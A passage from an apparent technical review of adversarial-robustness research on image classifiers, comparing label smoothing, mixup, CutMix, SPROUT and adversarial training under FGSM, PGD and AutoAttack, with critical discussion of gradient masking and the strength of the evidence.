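| ODI, 20 restarts | 0.15 | 49.13 | 52.71 |

MultiTargeted targets a different wrong class on each restart. APGD-CE is AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD. ODI uses starting points that make the network's logits differ widely between restarts.

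The smoothed network seems to be the most robust of the three under the first few attacks, and it has the best clean accuracy. But single-step FGSM fooled it more often than PGD did with 20 or 40 steps, which is one of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues describe. The PGD attacks could all move the same total distance, so those with more steps took smaller ones. Flat scores on a smoothed network can send PGD in a poor direction, and larger steps may help it escape.

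The last three attacks show that this network is not robust. ODI found an adversarial example for nearly every image, so the network's robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 is at most 0.15%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was only two points lower under ODI than under 20-step PGD.

It is less clear which change to the attack mattered most. The researchers rank the starting point first, step size second and the loss function last, but MultiTargeted and ODI both combine many restarts with other changes, and APGD-CE differs from ordinary PGD in both the number and the size of its steps. Only the two 20-step PGD attacks differ in the loss function alone, and there replacing cross-entropy with the margin made almost no difference.

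A second experiment does isolate the effect of the starting point. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation by minimising its size together with a loss, and it can start from any image. The researchers used the ℓ2 version and counted only perturbations of length up to 140/255, about 0.55. The smoothed network's accuracy was 37.83% when the attack started from the original image and 8.49% when it started from a completely black image. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 43.14% and 42.12%, respectively.

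### Adversarial examples from another network

An attacker who can't see a network's weights can't be misled by its gradients. To test this case, the researchers made adversarial examples against an undefended network and ran them on the same three defended networks.

| Source of the examples | Accuracy (%): smoothing, s = 0.9 | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on a plain network | 50.31 | 84.75 | 86.11 |
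| PGD on a plain network | 8.15 | 85.15 | 88.63 |
| Carlini–Wagner on a plain network | 9.23 | 85.19 | 87.90 |

Transferred PGD examples reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.15%, although 20 steps of PGD on its own gradients had only reduced it to 74.83%. This is another warning sign of gradient masking. The adversarially trained network lost less than two points from its clean accuracy. The TRADES figures are higher than the TRADES network's clean accuracy of 84.92%, so the tests may have used different images or the figures may contain an error, but this doesn't affect the result for smoothing.

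The result was much better in the logit regularization experiments, where a smoothed network kept 66.7% accuracy on ten-step PGD examples generated from a plain network and 67.3% on examples from another smoothed network. When the researchers increased the number of steps to 1,000 for examples from the other smoothed network, accuracy fell only to 60.8%. They concluded that smoothing is still useful as a defence against black-box attacks.

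The two experiments used different architectures and probably different amounts of smoothing, and neither paper explains the gap. It may be partly because the transferred attack was weaker in the more favourable experiment, where even an undefended network kept 26.8% accuracy. The benefit also nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100, where the smoothed network kept 37.0% accuracy and the plain one 33.3% against attacks transferred from a plain network.

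*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* still recommends smoothing where people need a low level of protection quickly, because it takes little compute and preserves clean accuracy. The transfer test weakens that advice, because an attacker without access to the weights could have fooled the network in that test by training a plain network and using it to make adversarial examples.

### Learned labels with mixup and noise

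Label smoothing fails on its own, but it might still work in combination with other methods that need little computation. Shafahi and colleagues proposed smoothing and logit squeezing as ways to imitate adversarial training, and in their MNIST analysis smoothing looked promising only when combined with Gaussian noise. *Self-Progressing Robust Training* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea with SPROUT, which combines noise, mixup and labels that change during training.

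SPROUT adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each image, then blends pairs of images using mixup with α = 0.2. It draws the label for each blend at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The parameters of that distribution are

(1 − s)y + sβ,

where y is the blended label, s is 0.01, and β is a list of K positive numbers that SPROUT learns. In ordinary smoothing, every class has the same number in place of β.

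At each update, the network's weights change to reduce the loss while β changes to increase it. SPROUT therefore searches for the labels that give the current network the highest loss, rather than the images, as adversarial training does. Updating β needs only one extra backward pass. On a VGG-16, an older image network, ten epochs (passes through the training data) took 147 seconds with plain training, 272 with SPROUT and 1,327 with adversarial training.

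Cheng and colleagues attacked the networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03. The last column gives accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with ten random restarts.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 200 steps | PGD, 100 steps, 10 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 80.32 | 36.63 | 36.01 | 36.8 |
| VGG-16, TRADES | 84.85 | 38.81 | 37.95 | 37.94 |
| VGG-16, SPROUT | 89.15 | 62.24 | 57.9 | 58.08 |
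| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 87.25 | 45.91 | 45.02 | 44.98 |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 84.92 | 56.23 | 55.96 | 56.01 |
| Wide ResNet, SPROUT | 90.56 | 66.23 | 64.30 | 64.32 |

On these figures, SPROUT is faster than adversarial training and has higher clean and robust accuracy. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the gain in robustness to the learned labels, but their test of each part of the method on a VGG-16 suggests otherwise.

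| Parts used | PGD, 20 steps (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Uniform label smoothing | 15.36 | 5.12 |
| Learned labels | 29.64 | 9.77 |
| Noise | 12.44 | 9.46 |
| Mixup and learned labels | 17.53 | 7.97 |
| Mixup and noise | 41.88 | 40.29 |
| Noise and learned labels | 55.27 | 53.79 |
| All three (SPROUT) | 62.64 | 58.93 |

Learned labels are clearly the best single part after 20 steps, but after 100 they do about as well as noise. No combination without noise reached 10% after 100 steps. Adding either mixup or learned labels to noise raised accuracy from 9.46% to at least 40%. SPROUT, which combines all three parts, reached 59% after 100 steps, while the accuracies of the separate parts add up to 19%. Most of the gain therefore comes from combining them, although Cheng and colleagues describe SPROUT's accuracy as close to the sum of its parts.

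This agrees with the theory of Carratino and colleagues, in which soft labels keep the gradient penalty active. But soft labels can also make PGD less effective. The breakdown can't separate the two effects because all its figures come from PGD.

Cheng and colleagues checked for masking with transferred attacks. PGD examples made against plain networks left SPROUT with 86.28% accuracy on the VGG-16 and 89.1% on the Wide ResNet, within three points of its clean accuracy. These figures are far above the 8.15% of the network with s = 0.9, and they make some real robustness plausible. They don't confirm the 58% or 64% accuracy under white-box attack, because examples designed for a plain network may miss the weak points of one trained with heavy noise.

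The other tests were easier. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack, SPROUT kept 85.21% accuracy and adversarial training kept 77.76%, but the test counted only perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.05, a tenth of a common limit. Paiton and colleagues found that even an ordinary network kept 51% accuracy at twice that length.

On ImageNet, Cheng and colleagues used PGD to make models predict randomly chosen wrong classes, which is harder for the attacker than causing any mistake. At ε = 0.015 (about 4/255), a ResNet-152 trained with SPROUT had 35.04% accuracy under attack, compared with 2.12% after plain training. They had no adversarially trained ResNet-152 for comparison.

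The main tests of SPROUT did not include AutoAttack, any gradient-free attack, or starting points chosen to vary the logits. Random restarts are a weaker check because they all begin close to the original image and use the same loss. SPROUT's results are the most promising for training without adversarial examples, but its lead over adversarial training remains unproven without tests against those stronger attacks.

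### What each attack can establish

An adversarial example is evidence against a network's robustness however the attacker found it, so the lowest accuracy under any attack matters most. A network that withstands eight attacks but not a ninth is not robust. High accuracy is harder to interpret, because an attack can fail for reasons specific to that attack.

High accuracy under FGSM shows only that one large step in one direction rarely works. The step may fail because the loss curves or because the gradient at the original image points the wrong way. FGSM is useful mainly as a check on other attacks, since many-step PGD should succeed at least as often as FGSM.

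Many-step PGD tests whether following the gradient repeatedly leads to a mistake. Its result is more credible if accuracy stops falling as the number of steps grows, but this alone doesn't show that the network is robust. The accuracy of the network with s = 0.9 fell by less than two percentage points between 20 and 40 steps, even though almost every image still had an adversarial example. The attacker also has to vary the step size, the starting point and the target class.

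Transferred and gradient-free attacks don't use the defended network's gradients, so they are good at exposing gradient masking. Neither can replace a white-box attack. Transferred examples may fail because the network they were made on has different weaknesses from the defended one, and a gradient-free search may run out of queries before it finds an adversarial example.

If a defence changes the test image, the attack must account for that change when computing gradients. Otherwise, high accuracy shows only that the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

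## Controlled comparisons of mixup with random augmentation

In the ImageNet attack tests by Zhang and colleagues, every network trained on random crops and flips, with or without mixup, so the tests show what mixup adds to random augmentation but not what it does alone. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) found the same limitation in all the earlier work they reviewed on mixup and similar methods. Every test used random augmentation, which they call classical augmentation, and only one setting for the share of training images to alter. Some also used adversarial training. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues argue that such tests can't show which component made a network more or less robust.

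The baseline determines how serious this confound is. If a network trained with mixup and crops beats one trained with neither, the crops may be the cause. Zhang and colleagues trained both networks with crops and flips, so these can't explain why the mixup network did better under FGSM. But mixup might help only when combined with crops and flips, and testing that requires training some networks without them.

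### One augmentation at a time

Hamid Eghbal-zadeh's group had already made this comparison on a smaller scale in *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020). They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with one of three kinds of augmentation. Random augmentation combined flips, crops, rotations of up to 2 degrees, and changes of up to 25% in brightness, contrast and saturation. Mixup used α = 1. The third kind replaced training images with new ones from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images of a given class. They varied the probability of altering a training image from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with three training runs per setting.

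Random augmentation gave the lowest clean error by a wide margin, reaching 5.39% when it altered 80% of the images. Mixup lowered clean error by less, and GAN images barely changed it.

The ranking was different under PGD. Although mixup improved clean accuracy, it significantly raised the error in all four main attacks, which allowed perturbations of Euclidean length 0.25 or 0.5 and took 10 or 100 steps. Networks trained with random augmentation or GAN images did much better. Mixup networks again had the highest error in every ℓ∞ attack, with ε from 0.03 to 0.1.

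The differences were clearest after ten attack steps and shrank under stronger attacks, which none of the networks withstood. Random augmentation did not help consistently either. When it altered more of the training images, error fell under the ℓ∞ attacks but rose under the 100-step ℓ2 attacks.

To look for a cause, the researchers estimated how giving a training image more weight would change the loss on a test image. Augmented images had more influence than original ones, both in raising and in lowering the loss. For mixup, these influence scores shifted towards negative values when the test images were adversarial, and the researchers concluded that the blended images raised the loss on them. But in their printed formula, a negative score means that giving the training image more weight lowers the loss. Unless their code used the opposite sign, the shift suggests that the blended images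 lowered the loss on adversarial images.

### Five methods with and without random augmentation

The 2024 experiments used a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues tested mixup, Manifold Mixup, CutMix and Cutout, which blanks out a square 16 pixels wide. On CIFAR-10 they also tested images from a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator. They used each method alone and with random augmentation, and again varied the share of images that random augmentation altered. In the combined runs, that share was half.

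The table gives their summary of the results, relative to a network trained without augmentation. Robustness here means accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, with perturbations limited to 1/255 per colour value or to a Euclidean length of 0.1.

| Method | Robustness, alone | Clean accuracy, alone | Robustness, with random augmentation | Clean accuracy, with random augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | much better | much better | – | – |
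| Mixup | much worse | slightly worse | slightly better | much better |
| Manifold Mixup | much worse | much better | slightly better | much better |
| CutMix | much worse | much better | slightly better | much better |
| Cutout | slightly worse | slightly better | much better | much better |
| Diffusion images | about the same | much worse | slightly better | slightly better |

Mixup, Manifold Mixup and CutMix all made the networks much less robust when used alone. The more training images they altered, the worse the networks did under attack. Many researchers apply mixup to every batch, the setting that reduced robustness most here. Adding random augmentation reversed this effect and made the share of altered images matter less.

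With random augmentation alone, robustness was "much better" than that of a network with no augmentation, but adding mixup reduced this to "slightly better". By this summary, mixup took away part of the benefit of crops and flips. However, the categories are coarse, and Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues describe the gain from adding random augmentation as large in every combination.

Mixup slightly improved clean accuracy in the 2020 study and slightly reduced it in the 2024 study. In both studies, mixup alone made networks easier to fool with adversarial examples.

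### The size of the attacks

The limit of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the Euclidean limit of 0.1 is a fifth of the common one. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues chose these sizes because they were just large enough to reveal differences between the networks. In their CIFAR-10 plots, error rates are roughly 60% to 95% at 1/255, about 88% to 100% at 2/255, and above about 98% at 4/255. At 8/255, every network misclassified almost every image.

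Random augmentation is therefore not a defence either. It helped against perturbations that change a colour value by one step on the 0 to 255 scale, but even then the best networks misclassified more than half of the images. The comparison ranks undefended networks by how quickly they fail. It doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for adversarially trained networks, because it included none.

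PGD may also have made the baseline look more robust than it was. A network trained without augmentation can become so confident that its loss gradients are too small for PGD to make progress, whereas mixup's soft labels limit confidence. Neither study used AutoAttack, which guards against this problem, but both included a measure that needs no gradients.

### Decision-function roughness

That measure is decision-function roughness, the share of random points near an image that the network puts in a different class from the image itself. With s test images and n random points around each, it is

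r = (1/s) Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(yᵢⱼ)],

where f is the predicted class and the points yᵢⱼ all lie at a distance of exactly ε from xᵢ. The 2020 study called the same quantity prediction-change stress and used 1,000 points per image. Sampling only at distance ε loses very little, because in 3,072 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies within 1% of its surface.

In *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk*, the methods hardly differed in how often predictions changed around test images when they altered only 10% of the training data. At 50% and 90%, mixup networks changed their predictions most often. As each method altered more images, predictions also changed more often around mixup's blends and less often around images from the other two methods. The result for test images is more informative than the result for blends, which is unsurprising because an even blend of a cat and a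 dog should lie close to the boundary between them.

The 2024 study found the same pattern. Mixup and CutMix produced the roughest decision functions and random augmentation the smoothest, and roughness was positively correlated with error under PGD across all the methods. Increasing the share of blended examples made mixup networks rougher, while changing the amount of random augmentation made little difference. Since roughness doesn't depend on gradients, the whole gap is unlikely to be due to PGD failing to find adversarial examples for the baseline.

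Roughness is far too small to approximate the probability that some point within ε changes the prediction, which is how Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues present it. In their main CIFAR-10 plots, roughness runs from about 0.3% to 1%, while PGD fooled the same networks on at least half of the images. A random step of length ε moves an image towards a flat boundary by only about ε/55, because most of the step goes in other directions. Roughness therefore mainly counts images that are already very close to the boundary. It would also rise if a smooth boundary moved closer to the images, so a high value does not prove that the boundary is irregular.

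These results do not necessarily contradict the finding by Yang and colleagues that mixup thickens the boundary. Thickness can grow simply because the logits shrink, whereas roughness depends only on which class has the highest logit. A mixup network's probabilities could change gradually over a long distance even if its boundary is close to many test images.

Roughness is harder to reconcile with the larger distances to the boundary that Oh and Yun measured for mixup, unless soft labels caused their PGD attack to overestimate those distances. No study has measured thickness, roughness and distance on the same networks, with and without crops, so the disagreement is unresolved.

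### Similarity to non-robust features

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also asked whether mixup teaches networks the wrong features. They used two altered versions of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and colleagues (2019) built. One keeps only the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and the other keeps those that an ordinary network uses. The latter features can predict the class well but mean nothing to people, and small perturbations can change them.

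The test used 10,000 images from each version and 10,000 augmented images. A pretrained network turned every image into 124,928 numbers, which the researchers reduced to 100 with principal component analysis. They then found the nearest neighbour of each augmented image among all the others. The table shows how often that neighbour came from each set.

| Augmentation | Augmented images (%) | Robust features (%) | Non-robust features (%) |
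|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | 77.83 | 8.81 | 13.36 |
| Mixup | 27.47 | 19.71 | 52.82 |
| CutMix | 16.22 | 30.13 | 53.65 |
| Cutout | 61.84 | 9.95 | 28.21 |
| Diffusion images | 43.43 | 17.73 | 38.84 |
| Random augmentation and mixup | 85.88 | 4.83 | 9.29 |
| Random augmentation and CutMix | 70.09 | 14.20 | 15.71 |
| Random augmentation and Cutout | 92.08 | 3.03 | 4.89 |
| Random augmentation and diffusion images | 79.48 | 8.22 | 12.30 |

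More than half of the mixup and CutMix images were closest to an image with non-robust features, compared with 13% of the randomly augmented images. The researchers suggest that this similarity could be a cause of the networks' vulnerability.

The figures support that explanation only weakly. Mixup and CutMix images were also closest to *robust* features more often than randomly augmented images were, because they so rarely resembled each other. Non-robust features were the nearest neighbour 2.7 times as often as robust ones for mixup, 1.8 times for CutMix and 2.8 times for Cutout, yet Cutout did much less harm than the other two. The combined methods don't fit the explanation either. Adding mixup to random augmentation lowered the share of non-robust neighbours from 13.36% to 9.29%, but that combination ranks below random augmentation alone in the robustness summary.

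The nearest-neighbour shares may partly reflect superficial similarities. For example, random crops and rotations can leave blank borders, which would make the augmented images resemble each other more than images from the other two sets.

### Label smoothing and mixup under one step

Eghbal-zadeh's group did not test label smoothing, but *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (Chun, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared it with mixup and several kinds of augmentation. The study trained a PyramidNet-200, a very deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Except in the first row of the table, all the networks trained on randomly cropped and flipped images. The attack was FGSM at ε = 8/255.

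| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, FGSM | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crops or flips | 78.17 | 9.37 | – | – |
| Crops and flips only | 83.55 | 15.80 | 76.32 | 8.15 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.51 | 14.92 | – | – |
| Label smoothing | 83.27 | 17.18 | 77.69 | 26.40 |
| Mixup | 84.37 | 36.15 | 77.42 | 24.40 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 84.09 | 44.16 | 77.59 | 30.57 |
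| CutMix | 85.77 | 11.12 | 78.40 | 30.96 |
| Adversarial training | 73.15 | 48.20 | – | – |

In Chun and colleagues' experiments, crops and flips raised accuracy under FGSM from 9.37% to 15.80%, which agrees with Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues. Adding mixup raised it by another 20 points, whereas Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues wrote in their summary that mixup reduced the benefit of random augmentation. Chun and colleagues did not train a network with mixup but without crops and flips, so their results don't show the effect of mixup alone.

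The difference in attacks probably explains much of this disagreement, because Chun and colleagues used only a single-step attack. The CIFAR-100 networks of Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues misclassified nearly every image under 100 steps of PGD at the same ε, with or without mixup. An FGSM accuracy of 36% is therefore poor evidence of robustness.

Mixup with label smoothing came within about four points of adversarial training, but this result is also less impressive than it looks, because Chun and colleagues used a weak version of adversarial training. They made its training examples with FGSM too, and training on one-step examples often gives little protection against attacks with many steps.

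Label smoothing alone raised accuracy under FGSM attack by about one point on CIFAR-100 and 18 on ImageNet. Chun and colleagues attribute its benefits to less confident predictions, but FGSM can't show whether those predictions made the networks more robust or only weakened the attack. CutMix's effect varied more, lowering accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 but raising it by 23 points on ImageNet.

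### The same comparison under AutoAttack

Amerehi and Healy (2024), in *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness*, repeated this kind of comparison with stronger attacks. Their method adds an extra class to the label for each kind of random change. A noisy photograph of a cat might have a label of 0.93 for "cat" and 0.07 for "noise". Like label smoothing, this takes a little probability away from the correct class. At test time, the method ignores the network's outputs for the extra classes.

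They also tested AugMix and AutoAugment, which searches for an effective set of random changes. All the networks were trained on cropped and flipped images. The table gives results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, with label augmentation for noise and brightness changes.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90.43 | 56.86 | 22.92 | 13.95 |
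| AugMix | 90.59 | 56.49 | 22.11 | 15.69 |
| AutoAugment | 91.66 | 56.14 | 19.51 | 15.38 |
| Mixup | 89.60 | 67.97 | 37.37 | 13.07 |
| Label smoothing | 90.93 | 72.99 | 43.40 | 15.77 |
| Label augmentation | 92.04 | 81.65 | 60.22 | 20.50 |

Under PGD, mixup raised accuracy by 14 points and label smoothing by 20, while AugMix and AutoAugment didn't help. Under AutoAttack, mixup was slightly worse than crops and flips alone, and label smoothing was less than two points better, about level with AugMix and AutoAugment. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.03% with crops and flips alone, 6.72% with mixup and 7.07% with label smoothing. Amerehi and Healy don't report the spread between training runs for the AutoAttack results, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

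These results reduce the disagreement between the studies, because mixup's advantage over random augmentation appears under weaker attacks and disappears under AutoAttack. They don't confirm that mixup does harm, since the loss of 0.9 points is too small and every network was trained with crops and flips.

Amerehi and Healy also isolated the effect of the labels by training networks on the same three kinds of random change, with and without the extra classes. Under PGD at ε = 0.3, accuracy was 5.2% for a network trained without the random changes, 6.1% with the changes alone, and 32.1% with label augmentation as well. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from changing the labels. But an attacker at ε = 0.3 can shift every colour value by 30% of its range, which is enough to obscure most of a photograph. The 32.1% accuracy is therefore more likely to mean that PGD failed than that the network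 is robust. They ran AutoAttack only at the smaller ε.

Even the AutoAttack figures look too high. The network trained only with crops and flips kept 13.95% accuracy, whereas the plain ResNet-18 in the logit regularization experiments had 0.0% after five steps of PGD at the same ε. The attacks may have been weaker than the stated ε implies, for example if ε applied to rescaled colour values. The adversarially trained networks are not a useful benchmark, because they were trained on perturbations of size 0.3, ten times the size in the main test. The PGD-trained network kept only 8.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than the network trained only with crops and flips.

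### A survey of 326 models

Larger comparisons don't separate the effects of these methods. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) tested 326 ImageNet models under FGSM and PGD, scoring each by the geometric mean of its two accuracies under attack, divided by its clean accuracy. The main analysis never changes mixup or label smoothing alone. The closest comparison covers 19 architectures trained with three modern recipes, which combine data augmentation with a different loss, newer optimisers and different training lengths.

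The average score rose from 0.12 with standard training to between 0.32 and 0.47 with these recipes. A separate group of 11 adversarially trained models averaged 0.52. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipes move the decision boundary farther from the images. They report very similar conclusions with AutoAttack across their models. But accuracy on images with common defects, again relative to clean accuracy, fell from 0.50 to 0.06 or less.

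The higher score cannot be attributed to any single component of the training recipes. The recipes differ mainly in training length, and the score was 0.32 after 100 epochs, 0.41 after 300 and 0.47 after 600, so longer training probably accounts for part of the gain.

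## Experiments combining mixup with adversarial training

Mixup alone leaves a network open to strong attacks, but researchers have combined it with adversarial training, mainly to limit robust overfitting and recover some of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In ordinary training, accuracy on new images rarely falls with longer training, so people often train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that in adversarial training, robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked images) can fall on new images as training continues. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at ε = 8/255, and cut the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update) after 100 epochs and again after 150. Soon after the first cut, robust accuracy on test images was 56.8%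 under ten steps of PGD. By the end it had fallen to 48.6%, although robust accuracy on the training images had continued to rise. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to about 14.5%.

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them throughout training, and kept the weights that best resisted the attacks. This gave a ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 53.1%, close to the 53.3% reached by the best weights in the run. With early stopping, plain adversarial training also matched TRADES, which had seemed clearly better. A new method can therefore appear to beat its baseline only because the baseline trained for too long.

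Rice and colleagues then tested other remedies by training to the end with the best setting they found for each. For mixup, they tried α values from 0.2 to 2.0, and 1.4 worked best. The table also includes Cutout.

| Accuracy (%) of a ResNet-18 | Robust, end of training | Robust, best weights | Clean, end of training | Clean, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1 | 53.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
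| Cutout | 51.2 | 53.3 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| Mixup, α = 1.4 | 50.9 | 53.7 | 76.7 | 81.0 |

Mixup slowed robust overfitting. The network's robust accuracy fluctuated a lot but tended to rise throughout training. However, training with mixup ended with robust accuracy two points lower than early stopping achieved, and clean accuracy five points lower. The network still overfitted when the blending was weak and underfitted when it was strong.

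Mixup's best weights led by 0.4 points, but Rice and colleagues picked those weights using the test images, and the difference is too small to count as an improvement. Ten-step PGD may also overestimate the robustness of networks trained with soft labels, so a stronger attack would be unlikely to increase mixup's lead. The only technique that clearly beat early stopping was adding 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, with which the best weights reached 59.8%.

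### Mixup with weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues found that mixup does help if the final network is an average of many versions of itself. During training they kept a second set of weights, θ′, and updated it after every step:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ.

Here θ is the current weights, and τ was 0.999. The average θ′ therefore covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about ten epochs with batches of 512 images. They used θ′ only for evaluation, so the averaging did not affect training.

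They expected weight averaging to work like an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. Members of an ensemble can correct each other's mistakes if they are about equally good but fail on different images. During robust overfitting, the newer weights are worse than the older ones and make the average worse, so averaging should help most when an augmentation keeps robust accuracy steady late in training, as mixup does.

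To test this, they trained Wide ResNets with 28 layers on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, using TRADES at ε = 8/255. They trained two networks for each setting, applied early stopping with 1,024 validation images, and kept the network that did better on those images. For the final test, they used AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, each with five restarts, followed by MultiTargeted with ten restarts. For two networks trained with CutMix, the result was within about 0.1 points of the full AutoAttack result, and the gradient-free Square Attack found no further adversarial examples. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain the gains.

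Without averaging, mixup's highest robust accuracy was clearly lower than that of random crops, but with averaging it was higher. The averaged network trained with crops slowly lost robust accuracy after the learning rate dropped, while the one trained with mixup kept improving until the end of training.

Rebuffi and colleagues also tested AutoAugment and RandAugment, which applies random changes from a fixed list, such as rotations and contrast shifts. The table gives robust accuracy for the same kind of Wide ResNet.

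| Augmentation | Robust accuracy (%), no averaging | Robust accuracy (%), averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27 | 49.74 |
| Random crops | 53.66 | 54.44 |
| RandAugment | – | 55.46 |
| Mixup, α = 0.2 | – | 55.62 |
| AutoAugment and random crops | – | 55.68 |
| RandAugment without three harmful changes | – | 56.51 |
| CutMix | 52.5 | 57.50 |
| CutMix and the shorter RandAugment | – | 58.09 |

Random crops made by far the largest difference, adding 11.4 points without averaging and 4.7 with it. Mixup was only about one point better than crops. (The gain is 0.91 points in the paper's main text, but 1.18 when calculated from the appendix figure used in the table.) AutoAugment, a richer form of random augmentation, did as well as mixup. Mixup's one-point lead over crops is uncertain because there were only two training runs per setting.

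CutMix has much better support. Rebuffi and colleagues found that it beat random crops by 1.8 to 3.6 points on all six architectures they tried. Under ℓ2 attacks of length 128/255, it raised accuracy from 72.56% to 76.12%. The gain was two points on Tiny-ImageNet but only half a point on SVHN, where a pasted rectangle can cover or add digits.

The ensemble explanation fits some of the evidence. On 10,000 test images, three sets of weights from late in one CutMix run had similar robust accuracy, but each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. Averaging raised the accuracy of CutMix networks by five points, compared with less than one point for networks trained with crops.

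The result without augmentation is harder to explain. Averaging added 7.5 points, more than it added with CutMix, even though a network that sees the same images in every epoch should overfit the most. Averaging can apparently help even when robust accuracy isn't steady.

### Why light blends worked best

Rebuffi and colleagues got their best mixup result with α = 0.2, and robust accuracy fell as α rose. At α = 0.2, the fainter image makes up only about a tenth of a typical blend. The best value for Rice and colleagues was 1.4, which gives much stronger blends. The two experiments used different networks and losses, but mixup also had a different role in each. Rice and colleagues relied on mixup alone to prevent overfitting until the last epoch, which requires strong blends. In the later experiment, early stopping and averaging also helped prevent overfitting, so the harm from strong blends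 probably mattered more.

Mixup with a large α leads to underfitting in adversarial training, which is already a hard task. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that a large α makes it harder by producing images far from any real photograph. When α is close to zero, the blended images are so similar to the originals that overfitting returns.

But unfamiliar images can't be the whole problem, because Cutout and CutMix worked best with windows 20 pixels wide, which can cover almost 40% of a CIFAR-10 image and make it look very different from the original. Rebuffi and colleagues propose that augmentations for adversarial training need to preserve low-level features, meaning fine local detail. CutMix keeps this detail intact inside each patch, whereas mixup blends two whole images, so their details interfere.

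As further evidence, they trained networks with one RandAugment change at a time, at two strengths. Inverting the colours lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 7 points relative to the median change. Posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels, lowered it by 0.6 points at the lower strength and 4.2 at the higher. Solarising, which inverts only the brighter pixels, lowered it by 2.2 points at the lower strength but did not lower it at the higher.

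These results support the hypothesis only indirectly. Inverting an image swaps light for dark without moving any edges, yet it did the most damage. Colour and brightness therefore seem to matter at least as much as edges. The experiment did not measure which features the mixup networks had lost.

### Interpolated adversarial training

Other methods build blending into adversarial training more closely. The aim of Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, was to recover clean accuracy without giving up robustness. Each update has four steps:

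1. Blend pairs of clean images and their labels, as in ordinary mixup, and compute the loss L_c.
2. Attack each clean image separately with seven steps of PGD.
3. Blend pairs of attacked images and their original labels, and compute the loss L_a.
4. Update the weights to reduce (L_c + L_a)/2.

The method barely lengthens adversarial training, since the attack takes most of the time. For a fair comparison, Lamb and colleagues also trained their baseline on both clean and attacked images. They used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and α = 1.

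| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 95.57 | 43.08 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Mixup alone | 96.75 | 67.37 | 7.25 | 0.73 |
| Adversarial training | 87.68 | 58.13 | 49.03 | 45.13 |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 93.55 | 66.17 | 50.12 | 45.11 |

Clean accuracy rose by almost six points, and accuracy under 20 steps of PGD did not change. On a ResNet-18, the method raised clean accuracy by four points and lowered accuracy under the same attack by 0.6 points. On SVHN, the Wide ResNet's accuracy fell from 46.53% to 41.60%, but it did not fall with a version of the method that blended internal features.

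The method's lead over adversarial training in the table shrank as the attacks got stronger, from eight points under FGSM to one under seven-step PGD and zero under twenty-step PGD, which is a reason for caution. Lamb and colleagues saw the same trend when they varied the number of attack steps at ε = 5/255. Their ResNet-18 was 1.1 points ahead of the baseline with five steps and 1.7 points behind with 1,000. They also confirmed that adversarial examples made on other networks worked less well than white-box attacks, which is evidence against severe gradient masking. They did not use AutoAttack, which was published a year later.

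Other researchers have since tested the method as a baseline for their own. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reproduced its high clean accuracy, with 92.57% on a Wide ResNet. That network's accuracy was 45.01% under ten steps of PGD but only 36.44% under 1,000. The paper's own method, which gives each training image its own perturbation size, lost only two percentage points between ten and 1,000 steps, ending at 46.54%.

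*Generalist* (2023) added an AutoAttack evaluation on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Its comparison includes adversarial training on attacked images only and on an equal mix of clean and attacked images.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, attacked images only | 84.32 | 48.29 | 44.37 |
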